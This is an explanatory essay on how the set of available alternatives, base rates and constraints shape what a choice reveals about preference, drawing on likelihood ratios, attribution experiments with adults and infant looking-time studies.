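# How the available alternatives change what a choice reveals about preference

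## What a choice can and cannot show

Observers often infer what a person likes from what that person takes, and how much they can learn depends on what else was available. Suppose a woman takes five toys from a box that holds mostly blue plastic flowers and a few red discs, and all five are red discs. An onlooker would probably conclude that she likes red discs. If the box had held only red discs, the onlooker would have little reason to think that she likes discs better than flowers, because anyone who took five toys from that box would have taken five red discs.

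The scene simplifies an experiment with preschoolers and a puppet from Kushnir, Xu and Wellman's *Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of others* (2010). Economists have tried to infer preferences from choices since the 1930s. Social psychologists took up the same problem in the 1960s, when they asked how people explain one another's behaviour. Engineers now face it when they build systems that estimate what people value from what they do.

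### Preferences and choice sets

A preference is a person's lasting tendency to value one kind of thing above another. The tendency must be lasting because people take many things that they don't particularly like. *Preschoolers' Understanding of Graded Preferences* (Hu, Lucas and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a colleague who picks up a stapler. Nobody concludes that she likes staplers, because she has paper to fasten. A colleague who buys an orange soda every day from a machine full of other drinks does seem to prefer it, and he will probably buy another tomorrow. A preference also requires a comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a person prefers X to Y, whereas she can desire X without reference to anything else. "She likes red discs" is therefore shorthand for saying that she likes them more than some alternative, which the sentence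 leaves out.

The choice set is all the options the chooser could have taken at that moment, including taking nothing if she was free to do that. If the woman drawing from the all-disc box could have walked away, her choice set had two options, a disc and no disc, and her five discs are some evidence that she would rather have one than go without. They are still no evidence about flowers. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, suggest that children may allow for this possibility when they watch a puppet draw from such a box, since the puppet could have done something else instead.

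A choice is constrained when the other options are absent, out of reach, forbidden, or would take too much money or effort. These conditions differ in severity, and the person is completely forced only when no second option exists. *The Role of Alternatives in Children's Reasoning about Constrained Choices*, a study of 5- to 12-year-olds, separates such cases from those in which a second option exists but is hard to get.

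The base rate is the share of the available items that are of the chosen kind. Lucas and colleagues give the base rates of the discs in the puppet experiment as 18%, 50% and 100%. If someone draws blindly from a large box, the chance of five discs in a row is about 1 in 5,300 at a base rate of 18% and 1 in 32 at 50%, and at 100% it is certain. Psychologists call it non-random sampling when a person draws a mix of items that blind drawing would be unlikely to produce, such as five discs from the box that held mostly flowers.

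Utility is a number for how much a person values an option, and an observer can use it to predict choices. A person is more likely to choose an option with higher utility, but not certain to, because moods and reasons that observers cannot see also affect the choice.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that someone who likes X would make the observed choice, divided by the probability that someone indifferent to X would make it.

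If X is the only option and the person has to take something, both those who like X and those who are indifferent take it 100% of the time. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1, so the observer learns nothing about whether the person likes X. If there is one alternative, an indifferent person takes X 50% of the time. Under the Luce choice rule (a standard formula for turning utilities into probabilities), a person for whom X is worth two units of utility more than the alternative takes it 88% of the time. The ratio is then 0.88 divided by 0.50, or 1.76.

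That is weak evidence. An observer who began with even odds that the person likes X should now put the probability at about 64%, and one who began at 20% should move to about 31%. No single choice between two options can give much stronger evidence, because even someone who would always take X produces a ratio of only 2. By a common rule of thumb in statistics, a ratio under 3 is almost no evidence.

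Repetition makes the evidence strong. If the person takes X five times out of five, and each choice is independent of the others, the ratios multiply to about 17. Someone who picks X at random and then sticks with it out of habit will also take X five times, but her choices aren't independent, so all five provide hardly more evidence than one. When only one option is available, repetition adds no evidence, because each choice has a ratio of 1 and the product stays at 1 however many discs come out of the box.

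A ratio of 1 is also not evidence against a preference. The person who takes the only sandwich on the tray may love that kind of sandwich. Amemiya et al. describe a choice from limited options as ambiguous, because it may have come from the person's desires or from the shortage of options, and the observer cannot tell which. She should therefore keep whatever belief she already had about the person's tastes.

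Researchers disagree about how far these ratios can be compared across situations. The philosopher Ian Hacking held that data support one hypothesis over another whenever the ratio exceeds 1, but he later doubted that the same ratio amounts to the same weight of evidence in every application. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that calibration can resolve this problem. Here it is enough that a ratio above 1 favours the preference and a ratio of exactly 1 favours neither hypothesis.

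Economists can reach the same conclusion about forced choices without using probabilities. In the simplest method of inferring preferences from choices, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, X counts as at least as good as Y if the person chooses X from some set that also contains Y. If the set contains only X, the choice shows only that X is at least as good as itself.

The method has trouble in other cases, however. The same entry describes Erna, a dinner guest who may have either the last apple in the fruit basket or no dessert. She declines the apple out of politeness, but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. An observer who sees only the first dinner will conclude that Erna prefers no dessert to an apple, and will be wrong about her taste in fruit. Besides weakening the evidence, the orange's absence changes what Erna does, because it makes taking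 the apple impolite.

### Four ways for an option to be improbable

The claim that less probable choices reveal more about preference is ambiguous, because "less probable" can mean that the option is scarce among the items present, that an indifferent chooser would be unlikely to pick it, that most people dislike it, or that it is hard to obtain. Each of these may support inferring a preference, but for a different reason.

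A blind draw tends to mirror the box, so five discs from a box where discs are scarce and flowers are common are a reason to think that the draw was not blind, and a liking for discs is one obvious explanation. But people seldom choose toys without looking. A woman who can see both kinds of toy and cares about neither might pick a kind at random, with equal odds, and then take the nearest toy of that kind. She would take a disc half the time whether discs made up 18% of the box or 82%. For a chooser like her, the base rate does not affect the likelihood ratio for each disc, which is the same as it would be with one disc and one flower on a table.

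An indifferent person can be unlikely to choose an option that isn't scarce, simply because it has rivals. With one item each of three kinds, an indifferent person takes X a third of the time, while a person who values X two units above both of the others takes it about 79% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is about 2.4, up from 1.76 with a single rival, because the person has chosen X over two alternatives instead of one.

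A choice that a random chooser would be unlikely to make can still carry no information about the preference in question. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) includes a case in which someone picks one of four bags of candy, all of which contain candy X. A random chooser would pick that particular bag only a quarter of the time but would get candy X every time, so the choice doesn't show whether the person likes candy X. In a milder example from the same paper, Alice orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If hers was the only box with eggplant, she may well be fond of eggplant. But if it was also the only box with a cookie, she may just have wanted the cookie.

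When one of the options is something most people dislike, the natural comparison is with a person of ordinary tastes, who is far from indifferent. Lucas and colleagues discuss an experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik in which an actor showed pleasure at raw broccoli and disgust at goldfish crackers, the reverse of what the watching children tended to like, and then held out her hand for some food. Broccoli made up 12.5% of the 14-month-olds' offers and 69% of the 18-month-olds'. Lucas and colleagues favour the explanation that the younger children assume everybody has the same tastes, so one unusual reaction counts for little against all the evidence that crackers are nicer. On this explanation, the older children have seen enough disagreement to accept that tastes differ, so they go by the actor's own reactions. *Young children infer preferences from a single action* (2016) reports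 that children of three and four were more likely to think someone preferred the worse of two toys after seeing that person take it once than when the person took neither toy.

An unpopular choice can change an observer's opinion more than a popular one does, yet leave the observer less sure of what the chooser prefers. Suppose one person in ten prefers broccoli to crackers and takes it 88% of the time, while the other nine prefer crackers and take broccoli 12% of the time. If a stranger takes the broccoli, the probability that she prefers it rises from 10% to about 45%. If she takes the crackers, the probability that she prefers them rises from 90% to between 98% and 99%.

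The effort needed to reach each option also changes what a choice reveals. Suppose the red disc is on a high shelf and the blue flower is within easy reach, and that reaching up takes away two units of utility, exactly as much as a disc-lover's extra liking for discs adds. An indifferent person now takes the disc only 12% of the time, while the disc-lover takes it 50% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is about 4.2, well above the 1.76 for two toys on a table, because few people who don't care which toy they get will reach up for the disc. If the toys are swapped, the disc-lover takes the disc 98% of the time, but the indifferent person also takes it 88% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 1.1. This is the milder kind of constrained choice, in which the alternative is available but harder to reach. Taking the disc here is still slight evidence of a preference for it, whereas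 taking it when there is no alternative is no evidence at all.

Several of these conditions hold at once in the toy box. The discs are scarce, someone picking carelessly would rarely get five of them, and anyone who wants them has to search among the flowers. An experiment that varies only the contents of the box cannot by itself show which of these conditions an observer is responding to.

An improbable outcome does not by itself show a stronger preference. In *Can preschoolers use probability to infer others' desires?*, Doan, Friedman and Denison told three-year-olds about two characters who each got a red gumball, one from a machine with mostly red gumballs and the other from a machine with mostly purple ones. Getting a red gumball from the mostly purple machine is less probable. But if the characters could choose their machine and not their gumball, the one who used the mostly red machine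 more likely wanted red, because a person who wanted red would choose that machine.

### Whether a preference exists and how strong it is

Evidence that is adequate to show that a person prefers X can be nearly useless for showing how much she prefers it. Hu and colleagues compare a person who chooses an object once, on the only occasion offered, with a person who chooses it 99 times out of 100. The first person has the higher rate, at 100%, but the second person's choices are much better evidence that she likes the object a lot.

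An observer can use the likelihood ratio to compare a strong preference with a moderate one. Suppose someone with a moderate preference takes X over Y 88% of the time and someone with a strong preference takes it 99% of the time. After one choice of X, the ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.88, or 1.125, which is almost no evidence either way. After 99 choices of X and one of Y, it is more than 9,000 in favour of the strong preference. A few choices can establish that someone prefers X, but the strength of that preference shows mainly in how often they choose Y instead, which takes a long record to see.

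"How strong" is ambiguous. It can mean that a person likes X best among the options or that she likes X a great deal, and either can be true without the other. Even a complete ranking of the options doesn't show how much more she likes one than the next. Jern and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with electric shocks to different places on the body. Someone who must take shock A, B or X and takes X has given good evidence that she minds X least, but she may still find all three excruciating. Someone else who accepts shocks A and X together when he could have had B alone presumably finds both A and X quite bearable, but his choice doesn't indicate which of the two he minds less.

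Before taking five red discs as evidence of a preference, an onlooker at the toy box therefore has to work out what else the woman could have taken, in what sense the discs were an unlikely pick, and whether choosing them shows that she likes them or that she likes them very much. When is an improbable choice stronger evidence of a preference, and what can an observer still learn from a choice made under constraint?

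## How adults judge free and forced choices: attribution research, 1965 to 1974

Social psychologists studied what unusual and constrained choices reveal well before anyone tested children on the question. They studied adults, and asked about opinions more often than toys. They called the subject attribution because they wanted to know which causes people attribute behaviour to. They used "disposition" to mean any lasting quality that could explain what someone does, such as a trait, an attitude or a preference.

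### Correspondent inference theory

Jones and Davis, in *From Acts to Dispositions* (1965), proposed that observers infer what a person wanted from the effects of the person's act. They called an inference correspondent when the same description fits both the act and the disposition, as when onlookers see someone dominate a meeting and conclude that the person is dominant. In their theory, an act reveals most when the person chose it freely, when it had effects that the rejected options lacked (its non-common effects), and when few people would have wanted those effects. The observer must also assume that the person knew about the effects beforehand.

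Suppose a nurse has three job offers that pay equally well. One is in the country and two are in the city, and one of the city jobs is all night shifts. She takes the night job. Her choice shows nothing about how much she cares for money, since she would have earned the same at any of them. It is some evidence that she likes the city, but the other city job would also have put her there. Only the night shifts set her job apart from both of the others, and most people would rather sleep at night, so an observer can conclude that she likes working nights more than most nurses do.

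Small changes to the story weaken that conclusion. If the night job also came with free childcare, she might have taken it for the childcare. If the job instead had day shifts and higher pay, the pay would be a non-common effect, but the observer would learn only that she wants more money, as nearly everyone does. And if a scholarship had obliged her to work at that hospital, the observer would have little reason to think she likes working nights.

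In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) explain that an inference about a person becomes more correspondent the further it places him from the observer's idea of the average. An inference can therefore be certain but low in correspondence. If everybody favours prohibition, an observer learns nothing new about a man by watching him vote for it, however sure she is that he favours it.

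### The discounting principle

Harold Kelley, another social psychologist, stated a more general rule that covers constraint. Under his discounting principle, an observer gives a cause less weight when other plausible causes of the same act are present (Kelley, 1973, quoted in Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022, *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*). How much less depends on whether the other cause is sufficient, meaning it would have produced the act by itself.

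Suppose half the guests at a dinner like fish, and a guest eats fish either if she likes it or if there is nothing else. A guest who picks fish from a full menu must like it. If fish was the only dish, that is enough to explain why she ate it, so discounting is complete. Her choice then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that she likes fish stays at 50%.

Complete discounting is right only when the other cause is sufficient. Kelley recognised that some acts need several causes at once. Winning a marathon takes both talent and training, so learning that the winner trained hard is no reason to doubt her talent. Walker and colleagues complain that later researchers often overlooked this and treated complete discounting as the correct response to any strong constraint.

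### Essays written on instruction

Jones and Harris tested the theory by varying both whether a speaker had chosen his side and whether that side was popular. They predicted that choice would matter a good deal for an unpopular position and hardly at all for a popular one, because observers would already expect the speaker to hold the popular view.

In their first experiment, 51 students at Duke University read a short essay on Castro's Cuba, supposedly a political science exam answer by a student at another university. Depending on the version of the exam question, the writer had to criticise Castro, had to defend him, or could pick a side. The readers then estimated the writer's true attitude on ten questionnaire items, which gave a score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). The readers' own scores averaged 32.

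A second experiment presented the essay as a debater's opening statement. The team adviser had either assigned the side or let the debater choose. In the third experiment, students heard tape-recorded speeches for or against racial segregation by a speaker with a Northern or a Southern accent. Scores in that experiment ran from 15 to 105, with higher scores meaning more opposition to segregation. The table gives the average attitude participants attributed to each speaker. Its last column compares the gap between the two sides when speakers were told which side to take with the gap when they chose freely.

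| Speaker and topic | Chose freely: for / against | Followed instructions: for / against | Instructed gap as share of free gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam writer, Castro | 59.6 / 17.4 | 44.1 / 22.9 | 50% |
| Debater, Castro | 57.7 / 22.9 | 41.3 / 23.7 | 51% |
| Northerner, segregation | 37.7 / 90.1 | 59.7 / 89.5 | 57% |
| Southerner, segregation | 28.9 / 80.8 | 47.9 / 73.2 | 49% |

The results fit the prediction about popularity well in two of the four rows. Free choice moved the estimate of the debater's attitude by 16 points when he defended Castro and by less than 1 point when he attacked him. For the Northerner, the figures were 22 points for a speech in favour of segregation and less than 1 for a speech against it. The exam writer's results also leaned in the predicted direction, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

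Choice mattered more when the Southerner defended segregation than when he opposed it, contrary to Jones and Harris's prediction. They had assumed that listeners would expect a Southerner to favour segregation, so that choice would matter mainly when he opposed it. They suggested afterwards that a Southern college student's views were hard to guess. Their own participants' scores give this some support, since the Southerners' scores varied more than the Northerners' and averaged 70, on the anti-segregation side of the scale's midpoint. However, the experiment did not test this explanation.

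The last column became much more famous than the hypothesis. If participants had discounted completely, the gap between their judgements of the two instructed speakers would have been zero, but the instruction only cut it roughly in half. Inattention is unlikely to explain this, because participants who read the instructed defence of Castro rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some participants had just written an essay to order themselves, but this made no consistent difference to their judgements.

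Readers also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, estimates for the writer who was told to defend Castro had a variance more than eight times as large as in any other group. Apparently some readers took the essay as the writer's real opinion, and others almost disregarded it.

Jones and Harris also asked what people infer when a speaker only partly follows instructions. Some debaters gave a balanced speech although their adviser had assigned them a side. On a scale where higher numbers meant a more favourable attitude to Castro, readers rated debaters told to attack Castro at about 40 and those told to defend him at 33. This difference is sensible, since a person under orders still chooses how fully to obey, and half-hearted obedience is evidence that he dislikes the order. But readers thought a debater who had resisted an order to attack Castro was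 no more favourable to Castro than one who had dutifully defended him. Jones and Harris took this as another sign that people give too little weight to instructions.

### The correspondence bias

Observers infer a disposition that matches the behaviour even when they know the situation constrained it, a pattern psychologists now call the correspondence bias. The better-known phrase "fundamental attribution error" properly refers to one explanation of the pattern, that people generally overrate the influence of dispositions and underrate that of situations. Critics suspected that the early results were artefacts of the procedure, but Jones (1979), in *The rocky road from acts to dispositions*, judged that the tendency had survived the criticism.

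It is harder to say whether this gap is an error. Jones and Harris saw that their speakers had kept some freedom. A student who loathed Castro could have refused the assignment, and one who argued well for Castro might have had practice defending him. In the segregation experiment they tried to weaken the second possibility by giving the speaker a list of stock arguments, but the gap remained. They conceded, though, that they would have expected no gap if the speaker had merely read out a text someone handed him.

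Walker, Smith and Vul (2015), in *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world*, based a full defence of the participants on this remaining freedom. They add a number for the person's disposition to a number for the situation's pressure, then convert the sum into a probability of acting, using the same kind of formula as the Luce choice rule. In their example of a museum donation jar, if 73% of visitors give when nobody is watching and 92% give when an attendant is watching, the average disposition is 1 and the attendant adds 1.5.

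An observer can run this calculation backwards to estimate a visitor's generosity from her behavior. Suppose the average visitor has a disposition of 0 and so gives half the time when left alone. If a visitor gives without any pressure, the observer's best estimate of her generosity rises from 0 to 0.39. It rises to 0.75 if she gives despite strong pressure not to, but only to 0.08 if she gives under equally strong pressure to do so. The last figure is above zero because a miser would have walked past the attendant without giving.

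The same reasoning applies to the essays. Suppose 30% of students support Castro and that, given a free choice of side, supporters defend him 88% of the time and opponents 12%. A freely written defence then has a likelihood ratio of about 7 in favour of support, and the probability that its writer is a supporter rises from 30% to 76%. Now suppose students are instructed to defend Castro, and the instruction is strong enough that a neutral student would comply 88% of the time. Supporters comply 98% of the time and opponents 50%, so the ratio falls to about 2 and the probability rises only to 46%. If everyone complied, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 30%.

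Walker and colleagues assumed the same 88% for neutral writers and obtained the pattern Jones and Harris had found, in which inferences from instructed essays were weaker but still definite. The assumption is plausible, since they cite a 1980 experiment by Sherman in which fewer than 70% of students complied when told to write in favour of a controversial university policy. In their 2022 paper they calculate that an observer should discount an instructed essay almost completely only if compliance exceeds about 98%.

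If researchers choose a model's numbers after seeing the results, the model can show that the participants might have been rational, but not that they were. A 1995 study by Morris and Larrick, which the 2022 paper describes, provides better evidence. They repeated the Castro experiment and also asked participants how likely people with different views were to write the essay, with and without instructions. On average, participants expected about 85% of people to comply, and their judgements of the writer's attitude were consistent with the probabilities they gave.

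People can also overrate the situation, which is hard to explain if they simply overrate dispositions. In a 1982 experiment by Quattrone, participants knew the writer's attitude and had to judge whether something in the situation had influenced his essay. They inferred situational pressure even when his attitude already explained what he wrote. Uncertainty about the effects of both attitude and situation would produce both biases.

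This explanation probably doesn't account for everything. Walker and colleagues leave aside other studies, which found that people draw stronger conclusions about dispositions when they are busy with another task. Being busy doesn't make an instruction any weaker, so some observers presumably do fail to allow for constraints they could have taken into account.

The essay experiments therefore show less about choices among objects than their reputation suggests. The instructed writer had an alternative, although a difficult one, so he was more like someone who could reach another toy on a high shelf than someone with only one toy to take. The results do not show that adults would infer a preference from a choice with no alternative, a case that psychologists later tested with children.

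### What the chooser gained and gave up

In 1974, Darren Newtson tested the idea of non-common effects directly, without constraining anyone's choice. As Jern and colleagues describe the experiment, participants read about two people who each had three ways to spend a Friday night: babysit for a professor, go to the beach with fraternity brothers, or fill in for a friend at the library. Both people babysat, but Newtson varied what the options offered. In one comparison, one person could win the professor's favour and also study while babysitting, while the other could only win the professor's favour. Participants judged which person was more ingratiating.

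Participants chose the person who had nothing else to gain from babysitting, since the other person might have done it to study. They also drew a stronger inference about someone who had passed up more attractions at the beach and the library.

Both results follow from the likelihood ratio. Suppose every attraction is worth one unit of utility, except that an ingratiating person values the professor's favour at three. If babysitting offers only the professor's favour and the one rival option has one attraction, the ratio in favour of ingratiation is 1.76. Adding time to study to the babysitting lowers the ratio to 1.3, because other people now have a good reason to babysit too. Adding a second attraction to the rival option instead raises the ratio to 2.7, because other people would then usually choose the rival option.

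Newtson's two principles could not settle a case in which they made opposite predictions. One person gained two things by babysitting and gave up two at the beach and two at the library. The other gained only the professor's favour and gave up one thing at each place. The second person should seem more ingratiating based on what they gained, but the first should based on what they gave up. With the utilities above, the ratio is about 2.4 for both people.

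Participants leaned towards the person who had gained only the professor's favour. Jern and Kemp report in *Decision factors that support preference learning* that Newtson had no clear explanation for this, and that he and others saw no logical reason for gains to count more than sacrifices. The explanation came decades later, from a model in which the observer is unsure how much the chooser values each of the other attractions.

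## What infants expect after seeing one object or two, 1998 to 2010

Attribution researchers could ask participants what a speaker really thought. Six-month-olds can't answer that question, so developmental psychologists instead measured how long babies looked at what they were shown.

### The looking-time method

Babies generally look longer at new things than at familiar ones. According to Macmillan's *How Infants Learn About the Environment*, a textbook chapter, even one-day-olds who had seen one checkerboard looked longer at another with squares of a different size. They must have noticed the difference and remembered the first board for at least a few seconds.

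The violation-of-expectation method uses looking time to study what infants believe. An experimenter shows an infant the same event several times and then changes something. Infants tend to look longer at events that go against their expectations than at events that fit them (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016, *Psychological Reasoning in Infancy*), so a researcher can compare looking times for two test events to find out which one the infant did not expect.

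Longer looking at one event shows that babies can tell the two events apart. Why they look longer is less certain, and researchers need control groups to narrow down the reason. Equal looking is harder to interpret, because the babies may have no expectation or one too weak to measure in a group of 16.

In 1998, Amanda Woodward's *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* used this method to test what infants notice when someone reaches for an object. Babies aged 6 and 9 months watched a hand reach for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right, and hold it until the trial ended. The trials were repeated until each baby's looking time had fallen to a preset level. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. In one test event, the hand reached to the same place as before and grasped the ball. In the other, it reached to the new place and grasped the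 bear.

Each test event changed either the toy or the path of the reach. The infants looked longer when the toy changed than when the path did, so they had apparently taken the reach to be for the bear and not just towards the left.

The difference in looking time is usually a few seconds. *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes* reports a replication in which 24 infants looked for an average of 9.6 seconds at the new toy and 7.3 seconds at the old one. Nineteen of them looked longer at the new toy.

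### Taking away the second object

In 2005 Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon ran a similar experiment with 5-month-olds to find out whether babies attribute goals only to people. They replaced the hand with a box that moved by itself. The box first moved back and forth alone, then, once two objects had appeared, moved to one of them and rested against it. When it later approached the other object, the infants looked longer, as infants had in Woodward's experiment with the hand. The effect disappeared if a long handle ran from the box through the side wall, which made it unclear whether the box controlled its own movements.

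Another group saw the box approach the same object, but the second object wasn't present until the test. These infants looked for about the same time whichever object the box approached. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* (Hernik and Southgate, 2012) reports that later studies found the same in infants from 3.5 to 12.5 months, with both human and non-human agents.

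Baillargeon and colleagues explain the equal looking times by proposing that the infants could not tell whether the agent approached the object because it liked the object or because nothing else was there. A similar explanation applies to the box that held only red discs.

In a 2007 experiment, Luo and Baillargeon hid the second object from the agent but left it visible to the 12-month-old infants. The agent sat behind two screens, one transparent and one opaque, with an object in front of each. She could see only the object in front of the transparent screen, and she repeatedly reached around and grasped it. The experimenters then removed the screens and swapped the objects' positions, and the infants looked equally long whichever object she took. If she had put the hidden object in place herself beforehand, they looked longer when she took that object than when she took the one she had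 grasped before.

Younger infants made the same distinction. Luo and Johnson (2009), in *Recognizing the role of perception in action at 6 months*, found that infants took repeated reaching for one object as a sign of preference only when the agent could detect both objects.

These experiments are more convincing than the original comparison because the infants have seen the object hidden from the agent all along, whereas an object that first appears at test might distract them by its novelty. The results also suggest that infants consider the options the agent knew about, not everything on the stage. Jones and Davis's account of adult observers had likewise required that the actor know the effects of the act.

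### When a single object is enough

Mikolaj Hernik and Victoria Southgate doubted the usual explanation of the one-object result. They understood it to mean that infants see a goal when an agent approaches a lone object, but cannot predict what the agent will do once it has a new option. They thought this would make goals nearly useless for prediction, because new options turn up all the time. Someone who sees A chasing B through a crowd expects A to keep chasing B, even without knowing how A feels about everyone else in the crowd.

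They suggested that infants had not attributed a goal to the agent, because a straight approach to a lone object gave too little evidence of one. If so, another sign of purpose should restore the effect, even though the infants would still know nothing about the agent's attitude to the new object.

Nine-month-olds watched an animation in which a red block travelled to a single target. One group saw the block go round a wall that blocked its way. A second group saw it take the same roundabout paths with no wall. In a follow-up experiment, a third group saw a wall too short to justify the detour. Each group had 16 infants. A second target appeared only during the test.

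| What the infants saw first | Looking when the block approached the new target | Looking when it approached the old target | Infants who looked longer at the new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary detour | 10.8 s | 7.4 s | 12 of 16 |
| Same path, no wall | 5.1 s | 6.0 s | 7 of 16 |
| Same path, wall too short | 7.6 s | 9.7 s | 8 of 16 |

Only the first group looked reliably longer when the block went to the new target. The third group tested whether infants had treated the wall itself as an object that the block rejected. If they had, the short wall should have had the same effect as the long one, and it didn't. The groups were small, but the difference between the first group and each of the others was statistically significant.

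This counts against the explanation that Hernik and Southgate set out to test, but it doesn't show that alternatives are irrelevant. They concluded that choosing one object over another is itself a sign that infants use to detect a goal, and that an efficient detour is another. Baillargeon and colleagues accept the result but describe it as evidence about liking, arguing that an agent that goes to necessary trouble to get a toy must have a positive disposition towards it. They also cite a 2011 experiment by Luo in which an agent kept approaching a single toy as the toy's position changed, and infants again concluded that the agent liked it.

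The findings are consistent with each other if the agent can also choose to do nothing. A direct approach is then like taking the red disc from the table, with a likelihood ratio of 1.76 if the utilities are the same. A necessary detour is like reaching up to the high shelf, with a ratio of about 4.2.

On those assumptions, however, four direct approaches should still produce a ratio of nearly 10, and infants in the one-object studies should have learned something. Perhaps they assumed that the agent had to approach whatever was there, which would bring the ratio back to 1. Or they may not have counted the approaches as four separate decisions. Baillargeon and colleagues point out that a ceiling fan also repeats the same motion, and Hernik and Southgate suggest that identical repetitions may be poor evidence of persistence. Nobody has shown which of these assumptions infants make.

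An agent's effort to reach an object still doesn't show whether it prefers that object to a new one. But if an observer knows that the agent likes the first object and knows nothing about its attitude to the second, the agent is more likely to choose the first. Infants seem to make this prediction in the two-object version too. After an agent has repeatedly chosen A over B, they expect it to choose A over an unfamiliar C, but they don't expect this if A was originally alone.

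### Association, goal or preference?

Song, Baillargeon and Fisher (2014), in *The Development of Infants’ Use of Novel Verbal Information*, argue that the one-object condition rules out the possibility that infants looked longer when the hand reached for a ball only because they had learned to associate the hand with the bear. The hand reaches for the toy just as regularly in that condition, yet infants tend to look equally at the two test events. The hidden-object experiments strengthen the argument because two groups of infants saw the same reaches for the same toy, and only the agent's knowledge differed.

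Simple association also does not easily explain an experiment that Woodward published in 1999. On every trial, 9-month-olds saw a person rest the back of her hand against the same one of two toys, yet they formed no expectation about which toy she would touch next. In a later study, 12-month-olds first practised lifting blocks with a Velcro band on the back of the hand. When they then saw someone wearing a similar band touch a toy in this way, they did form an expectation, presumably because they had learned what the gesture was for.

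Some researchers conclude from such training effects that babies understand an action by matching it to one they can perform. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Goal representation in the infant brain* notes that infants also attribute goals to agents whose movements are unlike any they can make themselves. Luo and Baillargeon's box is an example.

It is harder to tell whether infants attribute a goal or a preference to the person reaching. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) describes Woodward's experiment as a test of whether infants encode an object as the person's goal. Baillargeon and colleagues call it a preference task. A goal is what someone is trying to bring about now, whereas a preference lasts and involves a comparison. Woodward's test came straight after the repeated reaches, so a goal that persisted for a few minutes would explain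 her result as well as a lasting preference would.

A person who picks one toy over another may be avoiding the second rather than wanting the first, as Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out. The experiments that replaced the rejected object with a new one suggest that infants don't see the choice only as avoidance. If they did, they would have no reason to expect the agent to choose the same object again once the rejected one was gone.

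Tests that change the toys give better evidence for preference. Spaepen and Spelke (2007), in *Will any doll do?*, asked whether 12-month-olds think a person wants one particular toy or a kind of toy. Infants who had seen someone repeatedly choose a doll over a truck expected her to choose a doll again, even when both toys were new. From about 9 months, infants who have seen one person's choices form no expectation about what a second person will choose, so they don't assume that everyone shares the first person's taste. However, "get a doll" could still be a goal rather than a preference, since other people need not share a person's goals any more than her tastes.

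An experiment from 2014 with toy footballs comes closer to showing that infants compare options. Sixteen-month-olds who saw someone repeatedly choose a red football over a yellow one did not conclude that she preferred red. If they then saw her choose the yellow football over a green one, they expected her to choose red over green. The researchers inferred that infants had understood her choices as a ranking. She had also handled the red ball three times and the green one never, but this difference does not seem enough to explain the result. In the first version she had handled the red ball and never the yellow one, and infants showed no expectation about which she would choose.

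It is also uncertain whether babies form these expectations before the agent moves. In 2012, Cannon and Woodward tracked the eyes of 11-month-olds, who looked ahead to the toy the hand had grasped before. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, by contrast, reports that looking times and predictive glances gave different results. Longer looking may therefore sometimes reflect how a baby makes sense of an event afterwards rather than a failed prediction.

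### Probable and improbable samples

Suppose someone takes five red discs from a box of mostly blue flowers. To learn anything about that person's preference, an observer has to understand that the person could have taken flowers instead, and also sense that a blind draw would rarely produce five discs.

Fei Xu and Vashti Garcia tested 8-month-olds' sense of probability in 2008. An experimenter shook a closed box, shut her eyes and drew out five balls, either four red and one white or four white and one red. She then opened the front of the box to show nine red balls for every white one. A blind draw from this box is more than 700 times as likely to produce the mostly red sample as the mostly white one. The infants looked longer at the mostly white sample.

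The infants might simply have noticed that the white balls didn't match the red box behind them. To test this, the experimenter in a control experiment took the balls from her pocket, so they had no connection with the box. The displays looked the same as before, but the infants now looked about equally at both.

Six-month-olds did not pass this control. They looked longer at the mismatched balls even when the balls had come from the pocket, so they may have been reacting only to the colours when the balls came from the box. In *The emergence of probabilistic reasoning in very young infants*, Denison, Reed and Xu removed the mismatch by keeping two boxes on the stage, one with 60 pink balls and 15 yellow and the other with the reverse. Every display then had equal numbers of pink and yellow balls in the boxes, and only the box the sample came from made one sample less likely than the other.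 Five balls drawn blindly from the mostly pink box would be four pink and one yellow about 42% of the time, and four yellow and one pink about 0.5% of the time.

Sixteen 6-month-olds looked at the improbable sample for an average of 8.6 seconds and at the probable one for 6.0 seconds. Sixteen 4-month-olds showed no reliable difference, averaging 6.1 seconds for the improbable sample and 7.5 for the probable one. Denison and colleagues concluded that the ability emerges at around six months. However, the older infants could have ignored the second box and reacted only to a mismatch with the first. The researchers checked the gaze of six infants at each age, who looked at both boxes about equally often. This makes that explanation less likely, though the check was small.

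Knowing what to expect from a blind draw helps only if the observer can tell that the draw is blind. Xu and Denison examined this in 2009 by varying what 11-month-olds knew about an experimenter's preference and about whether she could see into the box. Someone who likes white balls and can see them may well take five white balls from a box that is mostly red. If she can't see what she is taking, her preference makes no difference and the sample should resemble the box. The infants' expectations depended on both her preference and whether she could see.

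What a sample shows about the objects also depends on how someone draws it. Suppose a quarter of the balls in a large box are blue and the rest yellow, and someone takes out three blue balls, all of which squeak. If she drew blindly, her chance of getting three blue balls was 1 in 64 whether or not yellow balls squeak, so the draw is no evidence about the yellow ones. If she was looking for balls that squeak, she was certain to get three blue balls if only blue ones squeak, but had a 1 in 64 chance if all the balls do. The likelihood ratio in favour of "only blue balls squeak" is therefore 64. It would be about 2.4 if three quarters of the balls were blue, and 4 if she had taken one ball from the mostly yellow box.

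The proportion of each colour in the box matters even though the person is choosing deliberately, because she is choosing balls for their squeak. If all the balls squeak, she has no reason to favour a colour, so the colours she takes will follow those proportions.

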